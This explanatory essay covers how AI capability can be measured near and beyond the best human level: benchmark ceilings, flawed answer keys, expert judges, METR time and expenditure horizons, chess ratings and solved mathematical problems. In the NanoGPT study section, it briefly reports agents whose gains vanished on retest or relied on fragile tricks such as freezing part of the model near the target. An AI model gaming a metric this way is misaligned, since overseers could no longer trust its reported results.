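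For a general system, the dates of the first and last crossings are often more useful than the one in the middle. If an employer can split up a job and give AI only some parts, the job begins to change as soon as AI is good enough at one part. If one person has to do the whole job and a single bad mistake ruins it, AI can't take over until it passes the required level on the hardest part. In the four-ability results, the first and last crossings are years apart.

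Jaggedness by itself doesn't mean that AI will never pass the best humans at everything. The best language models have improved without levelling off on all 18 ability scales in the framework that Romero and colleagues used, though only on text questions and without tools. If that continues, even AI's weakest abilities will eventually pass the best human's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, however, expect people to keep an advantage at some things for as long as human minds and AI systems work so differently. Either way, Schneider's warning applies to anyone waiting for AI to reach human level overall. By the time a system has no weaknesses that a person would find odd, it may have been far above the best humans at most other things for years.

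## Why do tests fail near the level of the best human?

All the scales described so far start from test scores, and most tests become less informative as AI approaches the best human. Some don't allow a score above the best human's. Others have mistakes in the answer key, rely on judges who can't recognise an answer better than their own, or count agreement with experts as success. One test can have several of these problems, but they need different remedies.

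### No room at the top

Two systems of different ability can both score 100%. Even two test-takers who each score 99% may differ in ability if the test doesn't distinguish well between strong performers, as Burden (2024) points out in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*. A system that gets questions like those in GPQA Diamond right 99% of the time will answer all 198 correctly in about one attempt out of seven. A system that makes a tenth as many mistakes will get a perfect score in about four attempts out of five, so a single perfect score can't show which of the two took the test. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, dropped GPQA Diamond from its overall index in September because the test was saturated.

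The gap between two scores near the maximum is also hard to interpret. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Claude Mythos 5 scored 99.8% and the older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96.7%, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Mythos 5 lost about a sixteenth as many marks as Opus 4.8, which might reflect much greater mathematical ability or just more careful write-ups. A model far stronger than either could have scored only 0.2 points higher than Mythos 5.

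Practical tasks can have ceilings too. Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* gives the example of self-driving cars, which have fewer accidents than human drivers. The cars have to obey speed limits, so their accident records can't show whether they would still be safer than people at much higher speeds.

Stricter scoring can reveal differences in reliability that looser scoring hides. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. When one success on a family was enough, 12 models scored between 98.5% and 100%. When a model had to succeed every time, the same 12 ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. But on tasks this easy, even the stricter rule can't reveal skill beyond the best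 human's.

Test designers can also remove the questions that strong models always get right. Artificial Analysis uses only 40 of the 70 science problems in CritPt v2, leaving out those that seven leading models solved on all five attempts. This leaves room for scores to rise, but it can also increase the share of faulty questions. If the answer key were wrong for three of the 70 problems, models would rarely get credit for them, so all three would probably be among the 40. The error rate would then rise from about 4% to 7.5%.

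### Humanity's Last Exam

The usual remedy for a saturated test is a harder one. Measures based on human working time need longer tasks, which are in short supply. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam because leading models already scored above 90% on older tests such as MMLU. Epoch AI reports that nearly 1,000 specialists contributed the exam's 2,500 questions, which cover more than 100 subjects, and competed for $500,000 in prizes.

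When *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, the best score on the full set was 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That model could use tools, which may account for part of the rise. A few months earlier, the top score in independent tests on the text-only questions was 55.5%, for Claude Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, *Humanity's Last Exam*).

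No single person could do well on specialist questions in 100 subjects, so AI probably passed the best human on this exam long ago. The exam can still separate models above that level because its answer key combines the knowledge of those 1,000 specialists, but it can't test for knowledge that none of them had.

A score of 74.2% is about 26 points below the maximum, but how much of that gap is room for improvement depends on how many of the official answers are right.

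### Mistakes in the answer key

Suppose experts write the key to a 1,000-question test and get 100 of the answers wrong. Three systems might score as follows:

| System | Marks on the 900 correct entries | Marks on the 100 wrong entries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 900 | 0 | 90% |
| Right on 95% of the 900, shares half of the experts' errors | 855 | 50 | 90.5% |
| Answers exactly as the experts do | 900 | 100 | 100% |

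The system that is always right comes last because scoring above 90% on this test requires matching some of the experts' mistakes. Beyond that point, a higher score is evidence of shared errors. A system can learn those errors from labelled examples, as on the language benchmarks discussed earlier, or from the textbooks the experts used.

Audits of Humanity's Last Exam suggest that its error rate was well above 10%. FutureHouse, a research organisation, used its own AI literature-search agent and some outside experts to check the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers to these questions, and attributes this to the organisers keeping only questions that leading models had failed.

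Selecting questions in this way concentrates errors even when contributors are careful. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and that models give the official answer to 70% of the other 950. Removing the questions that models get right leaves 285 sound ones. Nearly all of the 50 faulty questions remain, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions triples, from 5% to 15%.

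In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in the exam. They confirmed 668 as they stood, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. One repaired question concerned a technique in which one AI model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each piece. It asked how often the second model accepts if both are the same model. The official answer was less than 100% of the time, because computer chips introduce tiny numerical differences. The reviewers changed it to exactly 100%, which is right in theory, though an engineer might defend the original answer.

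OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the original text-only questions and 43% on the revised version. On the questions where the reviewers had changed the wording or the answer, its score rose from 14% to 52%.

These results allow a rough estimate of what an always-correct system would have scored on the original exam. The gain was 38 points on the changed questions and 10 points overall, so the changed questions must make up about a quarter of the exam. On those questions, GPT-5.2 earned about a quarter as many marks under the old version as under the new one. If an always-correct system lost marks in the same proportion, it would have scored about 81%. The same calculation for the other models gives estimates between 76% and 84%.

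If Anthropic used the original questions, Claude Fable 5.2 may be able to gain only 2 to 10 more points by answering correctly, not 26. This estimate leaves out any errors among the 689 unsettled questions, which would lower the highest achievable score further. But AI models helped the reviewers find faulty questions and suggest repairs, so the new answer key may favour answers that models tend to give.

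In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the exam in its index with HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions that the exam's creators had cleaned and refined. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it without tools. Compared with the original exam, more of the missing 32 points probably reflect the model's own mistakes, but any errors left in the answer key will matter more as scores rise. If 3% of the answers were wrong, they would account for less than a tenth of the marks missing at 68%, but more than half of those missing at 95%.

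Even questions that experts have carefully written and vetted can have this problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. The corrected version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Mathematicians could settle these cases by working through the proofs. In fields without proofs, when a system disagrees with the answer key, there may be only opinions to compare.

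### Judges who can't recognise a better answer

Many tasks have no answer key, so researchers ask experts to grade the work. Manheim imagines someone in 1970 who wants to measure progress in chess programs and asks grandmasters to grade their moves. For decades the method would have worked well, because the programs played worse than the graders. By the late 1990s it would have begun to fail, because the moves grandmasters preferred no longer always won. Ten years later the grades would have been meaningless. Nobody had to rely on them, because researchers could measure progress by having programs play one another.

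In medicine, a test may penalize an AI system for detecting a cancer before any radiologist can see it. Suppose 1,000 scans include 50 cancers that radiologists can see and 10 that they can't see yet. If the test is graded against radiologists' readings, a system that finds all 60 will appear to have raised ten false alarms, while a system that finds only the visible 50 will get a perfect score. The first system's advantage shows up only if someone checks a year later which patients developed cancer, and Manheim doubts that anyone would.

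Treatment recommendations are even harder to test. If an AI system recommends a drug that doctors believe is harmful, they will refuse to prescribe it, even if the patient would have recovered with it. The patient never takes the drug, so no outcome will show whether the system was right. A clinical trial could provide that evidence, but someone would first have to take the recommendation seriously enough to run one.

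Manheim's argument is strongest where experts see only the answer. People can often recognise a solution they could not have found, especially if the system explains it. A grandmaster who doubts a program's move can play through the next ten moves and see why it works, and the Go players discussed earlier improved after studying a program's play. But those players had reason to study it because it won games. An explanation from a system with no such record may persuade people without being correct.

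Replacing human judges with AI ones doesn't remove the problem. For one of its tests of office work, Artificial Analysis has AI judges from three developers compare pairs of reports, partly to limit the effect of any judge favouring its own model family. The resulting Elo ratings have no ceiling, but improvements that the judges can't recognise won't raise them.

### When agreement with experts is the target

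In some tests, success means predicting what experts will say. *TASTE*, a 2026 Anthropic study by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

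The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. That researcher's preference counts as the correct answer. Researchers who had not taken part in that discussion agreed with it an estimated 77% of the time. Before the discussions and the selection of clear cases, agreement was 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

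The models scored between about 41% and 60%. With 92 pairs, a model has to score about 60% for luck to be an unlikely explanation. Only Claude Fable 5 did, scoring 60% at maximum effort and 48% when set to reason briefly.

Present models are probably worse than experienced researchers at judging proposals. A low score could in principle mean that a model has better judgement than the researchers, but the mistakes that Baig and colleagues found suggest otherwise. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, though the order can't affect which proposal is better. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though they had seen the instructions telling the researchers not to focus on this.

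If models improve, the test will become much harder to interpret. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently picks it 87% of the time. Two researchers will then agree on about 77% of the pairs (0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77), and a flawless judge will score 87% when measured against the researchers' choices. But a model that has only learned these ten researchers' preferences could score as high or higher.

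The flawless judge could even score below the researchers. Suppose the whole field favours the worse proposal in 30% of the pairs, perhaps because a fashionable technique doesn't work. Suppose also that each researcher follows the field's view 87% of the time. The researchers still agree with one another 77% of the time, but the flawless judge scores 65% (0.7 × 0.87 + 0.3 × 0.13), only slightly above Claude Fable 5. So no score on TASTE can show that a model has better judgement than the experts.

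Baig and colleagues note that other researchers have scored research judgement against citation counts or experimental results. Citation counts still depend on what other researchers think. Experimental results avoid this problem, but many questions in AI safety concern future systems that nobody can experiment on yet.

### Results that don't depend on expert opinion

A test can measure performance better than the experts' if something other than their opinion determines the result, such as who wins a chess game or whether a patient survives. In software, the Artificial Analysis index includes both tests that rely on expert opinion and tests that don't. Terminal-Bench 4.0 counts a task as solved if the program passes every automatic check, while FrontierCode 2.0 also uses a rubric for whether a project's maintainers would accept the change. An excellent change that the rubric's writers would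 have disliked could pass the automatic checks but fail the rubric.

Checking is especially reliable in mathematics, where a program called Lean can verify proofs. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses Lean to test AI systems on 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, on a budget of $300 per problem. Because Lean checks the proofs, the test doesn't rely on an answer key that experts could get wrong or on a judge who has to be convinced. In the first round, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%). Epoch AI has since counted 17 of the 68 as solved, including any that people solved without AI.

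People still have to state each problem correctly. Of the 68 problems, 50 had been translated into Lean in earlier work. Epoch AI used AI to translate the other 18 and warns that those translations may contain errors. A valid proof of a mistranslated statement would not solve the original problem.

A test with independent checking still has a ceiling, since two systems that solve all 68 problems would tie. To avoid that, a test also needs a result that can keep improving, such as how fast a program runs. Generations of mathematicians have failed to solve some open problems, but others have had little serious attention, so solving one may not show that a system is better than the best human.

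## What does it mean to measure AI in human time or money?

Researchers can measure AI by how much human work its tasks would take, rather than by how many answers it gets right. Unlike an exam score, this scale has no maximum, because there can always be a longer or more expensive task. The best-known scale of this kind is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines it as the time people typically need for tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. METR has since proposed a similar measure in money.

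### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts by timing people. Version 1.1 of its test suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Typically about four people attempt a task as fast as they can, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For two times, this is the square root of their product, so the mean of 1 hour and 4 hours is 2 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

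The AI then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. A METR note on the statistics gives the formula:

chance of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Epoch index. METR picks the values of h and β that best fit the AI's passes and fails. When t equals h, the predicted chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

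Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in March 2026. With a slope of 0.6, which roughly fits METR's results for that model, the formula predicts 82% success on one-hour tasks, 50% on 12-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks. The model's 80% time horizon, the task length at which predicted success is 80%, is about 1.2 hours, so a model with a 12-hour horizon can fail one in five tasks that take a person little more than an hour.

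The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work on its own. AI is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

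A time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, not where the AI falls in the range of human ability. An AI may be faster than every person who attempted those tasks but less reliable than most.

### Whose hours?

METR times skilled professionals who have an average of about five years of relevant experience, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They are not the best in the world, and one of the method's main authors writes in a METR note on its limits that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster. Those timed also start each task with little background knowledge, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knew the project would need less time.

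As with other human baselines, the choice of people changes the result. If a stronger group took half as long on every task, every AI's horizon would halve, but the time it takes for horizons to double would stay the same.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, supports this. If the human times were systematically off by as much as the timed people typically differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the latest reported pace, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress. The choice of people therefore matters much more for what a 12-hour horizon means than for when AI reaches a given level.

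This would not hold if METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks. Those tasks would then look too short compared with the easier ones, which would also distort the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR. METR also leaves out failed attempts when it calculates human times, and accounting for them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

### Where the tasks ran out

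By spring 2026 the best models were near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. METR put only five of the 228 tasks at 16 hours or more of human work, and none at over 30. In May it estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

Progress was faster than even METR's own staff expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she guessed in January that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, and she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its uncertainty interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

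With so few long tasks, the result depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The model's few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve flatter, so the curve fell to 50% at a longer task length. Using only the tasks METR had kept private also lowered the horizon, to about 7 hours.

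The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of experts' estimates are within a factor of 4. A task that an expert puts at 16 hours could therefore take from 4 to 64 hours. The longest times are also more likely to be too high than too low. By one method, correcting for this would lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

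In November 2026, METR published new measurements that included much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In 2025, METR had measured a doubling every 6 to 7 months and extrapolated to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. If the horizon was 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours around the middle of 2027.

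The longer tasks extend the top of the scale, but the human times for the new suite are mostly estimates, because timing people on long tasks is expensive. At $150 an hour, four attempts at a one-month task would cost about $100,000, and some of those attempts would fail. As AI improves, a scale that was first based on timing people depends more and more on experts' guesses about how long people would take.

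### Are all hours equally hard?

A tenfold increase in the time horizon doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for AI and compared this with how long it took humans. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nobody can check whether difficulty also levels off among month-long tasks until there are enough of them.

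The differences between kinds of work are larger still. METR found that models' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks, partly because the models processed images poorly. One of the main researchers behind the time horizon estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

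Work inside AI companies may be harder for AI than METR's tasks, too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's trend. Faisal reports that, at 80% success, Naam got a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. The METR-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly 9 and 6 hours. Those estimates were extrapolated from Epoch's index, so the comparison doesn't directly test METR's own measurements. Still, a gap this large is a good reason not to treat a horizon on self-contained, automatically scored tasks as the length of real job an AI can take over.

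METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design tests of AI that METR could use in its research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Human time is a poor measure of difficulty here, because a person might take as long to write a useless design as an excellent one.

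### Should the horizon become infinite?

The note on the method's limits mentions "a good argument that AGI would have an infinite time horizon". An AI that could do anything a person can would be able to complete any task people can, however long. If that is right, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially, because a quantity that doubles at regular intervals is always finite.

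But people fail at long projects too. Suppose they complete 90% of one-week projects, 60% of one-year projects and 30% of ten-year projects. An AI with the same success rates would drop below 50% between one and ten years, so its horizon would be finite by METR's definition, even though it was as reliable as people at every length. Its horizon would be infinite only if the term meant the longest task on which AI does at least as well as people.

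So matching human reliability is not enough to make METR's horizon infinite. The AI would have to succeed more than 50% of the time however long the task, perhaps by catching nearly all of its own mistakes. METR's formula can't describe such an AI, because with any slope above zero the predicted success rate falls below 50% on long enough tasks.

The data don't settle how fast the horizon will grow. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity on a particular date. The doubling time has since shortened, as expected under the argument for an infinite horizon. But a one-time speed-up could also explain this, and the newest figure comes from different tasks. In the AI Futures timelines model, which extrapolates the trend, changing the assumption about how quickly doublings speed up can move the arrival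 of the first "Automated Coder" from 2028 to 2050.

The dispute matters less for the unit itself. A working life of 40 years is about 80,000 hours, which is 11 doublings from a 40-hour week. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take a little over three years. By early 2030, then, even ordinary exponential growth would take the horizon past the longest task one person could finish. Beyond that point, a task's length in human time could only describe the work of several people, who might work in parallel.

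### Comparing what money buys

A time horizon also depends on how much computing power the AI may use. A METR review of capability measures cites tests by AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, that limited models to 2.5 million tokens, or short pieces of text. Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that the institute couldn't calculate a horizon. The review therefore treats performance as a function of spending. The human score curve, s_H(x), is the score a person reaches by spending x. The agent's score curve, s_A(x), is the score reached with the same amount by an AI agent, a system that works through a task on its own. Spending can be measured in hours, but measuring it in money allows wages, AI use and the cost of experiments to be added together.

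Reading a curve backwards gives the cost of a result. If y is a score, s_H⁻¹(y) is the least a person has to spend to reach it. Three of METR's measures follow from the two curves:

| Measure | What it gives | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Human-equivalent expenditure | What a person would spend to match the agent's result on budget x | s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) |
| Expenditure horizon | The largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a person | largest x where s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x) |
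| Human-relative cost | How many times as much a person spends as the agent to reach score y | s_H⁻¹(y) / s_A⁻¹(y) |

The time horizon, by contrast, uses one point on the human curve for each task and records only whether the AI reached it. An agent that narrowly misses the required score counts the same as one that achieves nothing.

METR's researchers expected the curves to cross, because on most tasks agents had done better than people with small budgets and worse with large ones. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the curves cross.

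### The NanoGPT study

In July 2026 METR measured expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, the project's 38 contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2.

To estimate the human curve, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. The two had spent about 142 hours on improvements totaling 9.8%, or 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record, and raised its estimates by 58% because it had underestimated the hours for those six. The overall figure was about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

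This price is very rough. One of the six records took 5 hours for a 1.3% improvement, or about $580 per 1%. Another took 16 hours for 0.3%, or $8,000 per 1%. The price also leaves out about 500 hours that one contributor reported spending on background thinking and discussion over the year, which is a lot compared with the 1,650 hours METR estimates everyone spent on all 82 records.

If each 1% improvement costs a person a constant $2,500, the human curve is a straight line. Suppose an agent finds a 1.2% improvement for $800 and then nothing more, however much it spends. A person would need 1.2 × $2,500, or $3,000, to do as well. With a budget between $800 and $3,000, the agent is the better choice. With $10,000, a person would find a 4% improvement, while the agent would still be at 1.2%. The curves cross at $3,000, which is the agent's expenditure horizon.

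If a newer version of the agent found the same 1.2% for $80, its horizon would still be $3,000, but its human-relative cost would rise from 3.75 to 37.5. When an agent stalls, its horizon depends on how far it gets, while its human-relative cost depends on how much it spends to get that far.

METR's real agents behaved much like this. METR ran six, each with a different model, and let them spend up to $10,000 over five days. They started from the 78th record, a training time of about 86 seconds set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their programs, so their horizons were $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300, and METR summarises the whole range as $0 to $3,000. Claude Opus 4.8 made the largest improvement, about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%.

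The project's maintainer estimated that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth accepting. Other changes were fragile tricks, such as freezing part of the model once it was very close to the target. The agents also spent money inefficiently, with experiments making up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks fixing this would hardly change the horizons, for the same reason as in the example. The agents' main problem was running out of good ideas.

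The horizons are very sensitive to the assumed price of human progress:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Between the first two rows, the human cost rises by a factor of 2.5, Opus 4.8's horizon rises by a factor of 27, and the two models switch order. When two curves run close together, a small change in the slope of one can move their crossing point a long way. The $14,400 figure is more than the maximum budget for a run, so it also depends on an assumption about what the agent would have done with more money. Given how uncertain METR's price is, the safest conclusion from the study is that the newer agents could make real but small improvements and the older ones could not.

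Measuring in money also changes which human AI is compared with. METR chose $150 an hour to match a reasonable starting salary for a junior AI researcher. A researcher who worked twice as fast for twice the pay would have the same curve. The expenditure horizon therefore compares AI with the market price of human work. Employers need that comparison, but it doesn't show how AI compares with the best human.

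### When AI is better at every budget

An agent that never stalls may be ahead of people at every budget. The table compares the stalled agent from the example with two imaginary agents that keep improving at a steady rate. People still pay $2,500 for each 1%.

| | Stalls at 1.2% after $800 | Pays $250 per 1% | Pays $25 per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expenditure horizon | $3,000 | No finite value | No finite value |
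| Human-equivalent expenditure of a $1,000 budget | $3,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Human-relative cost at a 1.2% improvement | 3.75 | 10 | 100 |

The last two agents outperform people at every budget, so their curves never cross the human one and there is no largest budget at which they do at least as well. The expenditure horizon therefore can't distinguish them, even though one costs a tenth as much as the other. It can only show that AI has overtaken people on the task. METR points out that if this happened across all the research that goes into leading AI models, it would meet many definitions of automated AI research.

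The human-relative cost still distinguishes the two agents, as long as they are compared at a score that people can reach. This ratio changes with the score unless the agent is cheaper by the same factor at every score. If an agent finds the first 1% for $25 and the next 1% for $1,000, its advantage is 100 times at 1% but only about 5 times at 2%. Anyone who quotes the ratio should also state the score.

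Human-relative cost is undefined when people could not match the agent's score on any budget, because the numerator of the ratio is the amount they would have to spend to match it. For example, more thinking time would improve Magnus Carlsen's chess, but probably no amount of it would let him win a match against today's best program. Human-equivalent expenditure is undefined in the same cases because it needs the same figure.

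Extending the human line is an unreliable way to avoid the problem. METR found a stable price per 1% only while people were cutting the training time from about 3 minutes to 1.5, and it doubts that the price would hold over a wider range. A straight line at $2,500 for each 1% of the starting time would imply that people could cut the training time to zero for $250,000.

Failed human attempts can give a lower bound on the human-relative cost. If people have spent $1 million on a mathematical problem without solving it, and an AI system solves it for $300, the human-relative cost is probably above 3,300. It might be 4,000 or a million, or people might never have solved the problem. If an agent is ahead of people at every budget, METR suggests measuring its returns in the same way as people's, by how much it has to spend to gain another 1%.

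## How can systems be measured without a human reference?

Measures based on the time or money people would need to match a system's result stop working when no amount of either would be enough. Other measures don't require a person to have done the task. Researchers can make systems compete with one another, record what their work achieves, or test how well they predict text that wasn't in their training data.

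Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, think the human scale was misleading even before AI surpassed it. They say Magnus Carlsen isn't good at chess compared with the best computers, and that writing a program that plays much better than he does is no longer particularly difficult. In their view, he seems brilliant because people in general are bad at the game.

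### Contests between systems

In July 2020 the top chess program on the Swedish rating list had a rating of 3558, which was 676 points above Carlsen's record of 2882. By the Elo formula, a player with that lead should score about 98%, which could mean losing two games in a hundred or, more realistically, drawing four and losing none. According to *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?*, by 2016 almost a decade had passed since any person had won a game against a top program. The same essay gives a newer rating of 3640 for Stockfish 17, a program from 2024, which is a lead of 758 points and an expected score of 98.7%.

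The rating gap between programs and people is less certain than the gap between two programs, because programs get their ratings by playing each other and so do people. Adding 100 points to every program's rating would leave every prediction about games between programs unchanged, but it would make all of them look 100 points further ahead of Carlsen. Only games between people and programs can establish the distance between the two groups, and there is little reason to play them when the winner is so predictable. If the 676-point lead were wrong by 100 points either way, the program's expected score would be between 96.5% and 98.9%. The program would still clearly be stronger, but the error matters to a forecaster who wants to know how much stronger. Ratings from different lists have the same problem, so the 82 points between 3558 and 3640 aren't a reliable measure of progress since 2020.

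A rating also describes strength only in the kind of game that produced it. The essay's writer, who is rated about 1300, beat a modern version of Stockfish that started without its queen, but would not expect to beat Carlsen with the same handicap. The writer guesses that Stockfish kept playing as if the game were normal, while Carlsen would adapt. A program trained to play from behind would probably have won.

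Contests need rules that decide who won, and they can't distinguish between systems when neither side can lose. Two perfect draughts programs would draw every game, and so would a perfect program and a slightly weaker one that happened never to make a losing mistake. Performance in chess must have an upper bound, because chess is a finite game and a perfect player could not improve, although AI Impacts knew of no such bound.

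### Results in the world

Some tasks have results that anyone can measure without an opponent, such as how long a program takes to run or how much a design costs to build. In the NanoGPT speedrun described earlier, a method that trains the model in 80 seconds beats one that takes 86, whether a person or an AI invented it. The scale has room for improvement well beyond the best human result. But saving a second may take far more skill late in the speedrun's history than early on, and a result's usefulness can be a bad guide to how hard it was to find.

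An extreme case is a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal such as a sound into its frequencies. The standard method needs about n log n steps for n data points, and OpenAI's AI found one that needs fewer. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the improvement as an exponent of 0.9999999999999 on log n. For a billion data points, and with the same overheads as before, that would save less than one step in a trillion. Measuring running time would not reveal the achievement, though it overturned a belief about what was possible. Aaronson expects no practical use for it soon, but thinks that mathematicians who understood the ideas behind this and other recent AI results would eventually put some of those ideas to use. A measure based on practical results could take many years to reflect their value.

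Forecasts can be scored in a similar way, without a human forecaster for comparison. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a lower average over many questions is better. But a forecast about 2035 can't be scored until then. Nobody knows the best achievable score either, because it depends on how predictable the events are. On a fair coin toss, even a perfect forecaster can do no better on average than to say 50%, which scores 0.25.

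Goldfeder and colleagues would measure how quickly a system adapts to a new task. For example, a researcher could count how many games a system plays before it reaches a given chess rating. The count needs no human player, but it depends heavily on what the system already knows. A system trained on thousands of chess books will seem to learn much faster than one with no prior exposure to chess. The AI researcher François Chollet, whose definition of intelligence Goldfeder and colleagues discuss, therefore measures learning relative to a system's prior knowledge and experience. This would be hard to do for a model trained on much of the internet, because few tasks are entirely new to it.

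### Counting solved problems

Mathematics has long lists of questions that no person has answered, and AI has recently been answering them. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, then counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. In the six months to early December 2026, 32 were resolved, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

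AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* gives an older estimate of the human pace. It found that the time to a proof for conjectures listed on Wikipedia had a half-life of about 100 years, though it warns that several biases probably distort the figure. At that rate, mathematicians would resolve about 21 of 100 problems in 34 years, which is consistent with djbinder's finding that they resolved fewer than 32. In six months they would resolve about a third of one problem, and the recent pace is roughly 90 times that.

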